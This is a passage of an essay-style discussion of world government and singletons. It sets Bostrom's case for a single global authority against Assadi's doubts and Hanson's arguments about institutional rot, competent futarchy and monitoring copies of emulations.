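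### Conflict on the way to control

Even people who would welcome a world government might die in a war over its creation. A country that expects its rival to be ten times richer in three years has a reason to attack while it still can. The rival could promise to leave it alone, but once the rival was dominant, nobody could hold it to the promise. Shulman's example of two powers made up of superorganisms suggests that retaliation might not deter such powers, so the danger could be greater than between human states.

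Bostrom thinks a permanent winning alliance would be a kind of singleton, but he would prefer to create one by agreement. He suggests that better surveillance and lie detection could help, and that a series of catastrophes might persuade governments that a divided world is too dangerous. He also cites a long historical trend towards larger political units. Assadi accepts the trend but observes that no state has ever ruled the whole world. A world state that lasted a million years before breaking up would still have existed for only a tiny part of the time Earth can support life.

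Assadi also questions whether anybody could deliberately create such a government. Someone who believes that competition shapes history and that leaders' decisions matter little has more reason to worry about an evolutionary future, but less reason to expect any decision to prevent it. He thinks it may be more promising to promote agreements among many powers than a world government.

### Hanson on rot and competence

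Some of Hanson's objections concern what happens to large institutions over time. In *Will World Government Rot?* (2021), he grants that global governance could bring more trade, common standards and an end to war between states. But he warns that without outside competition, politicians could concentrate on fighting over the spoils and suppressing dissent, and a single bad decision could ruin everyone.

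Hanson adds "rot" to these familiar costs, meaning the tendency of many complex systems to become less flexible until something replaces them. Software gets harder to change as its parts become entangled, until its owners discard it and start again. Legal codes grow in a similar way, although rulers such as the Roman emperor Justinian have sometimes simplified them. Old firms grow more slowly than young ones, and empires fall. Hanson later added a reference to *The vulnerability of aging states* (2023), in which Marten Scheffer and colleagues found that premodern states decayed with age. But biospheres and industries with many competing firms keep improving, because new members replace the ones that decay.

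Hanson doesn't claim to know which group a world government belongs to. The analogies are suggestive, but they differ on an important detail, because he reports that a firm's chance of dying doesn't seem to depend on its age. Saved states could keep officials as energetic and loyal as they were on their first day, but the laws those officials applied would still accumulate exceptions. If rot depends on how much legislators do, a parliament of emulations running at 1,000 times human speed might produce a thousand years' worth of entangled law in one year.

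Rot would also weaken the case for a singleton, because a government that collapses after a few centuries can't protect eudaemonic agents forever. It would weaken the fear of permanent tyranny for the same reason. But the collapse might be very destructive, and competition would start again afterwards.

In the later post *Beware Competent World Govt*, Hanson worries about the opposite case. He had assumed that a world government would be too incompetent to last, since present forms of government seem to get worse with size. He then realised that this might change under futarchy, a system he has long promoted in which people choose measurable goals and betting markets judge which policies would achieve them. A world futarchy told to preserve itself for as long as possible and keep its residents pleased might do both very well. It could prevent any rival from appearing while the population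 shrank comfortably towards extinction. He has also worried that a world government might ban the settlement of other planets.

Hanson still leaves room for steering. In the same post, he suggests that a large regional futarchy might get humanity to the stars if it were committed to a long-term goal that a collapsed civilisation couldn't reach. So he objects less to control over a large area than to control with the wrong goal and no rivals. Bostrom's singleton would have no rivals by definition, so a good outcome would depend on choosing its goals well.

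Hanson asks whether it would be enough to keep global institutions simple and modular, with few parts depending on one another. An authority that only enforced limits on copying and punished hardware theft might suit both him and Bostrom better than a full world government. It would have few laws that could become entangled, and countries could still compete over everything else. But to find hidden copies, it would need access to almost every computer worldwide, including those running emulations that criticized it.
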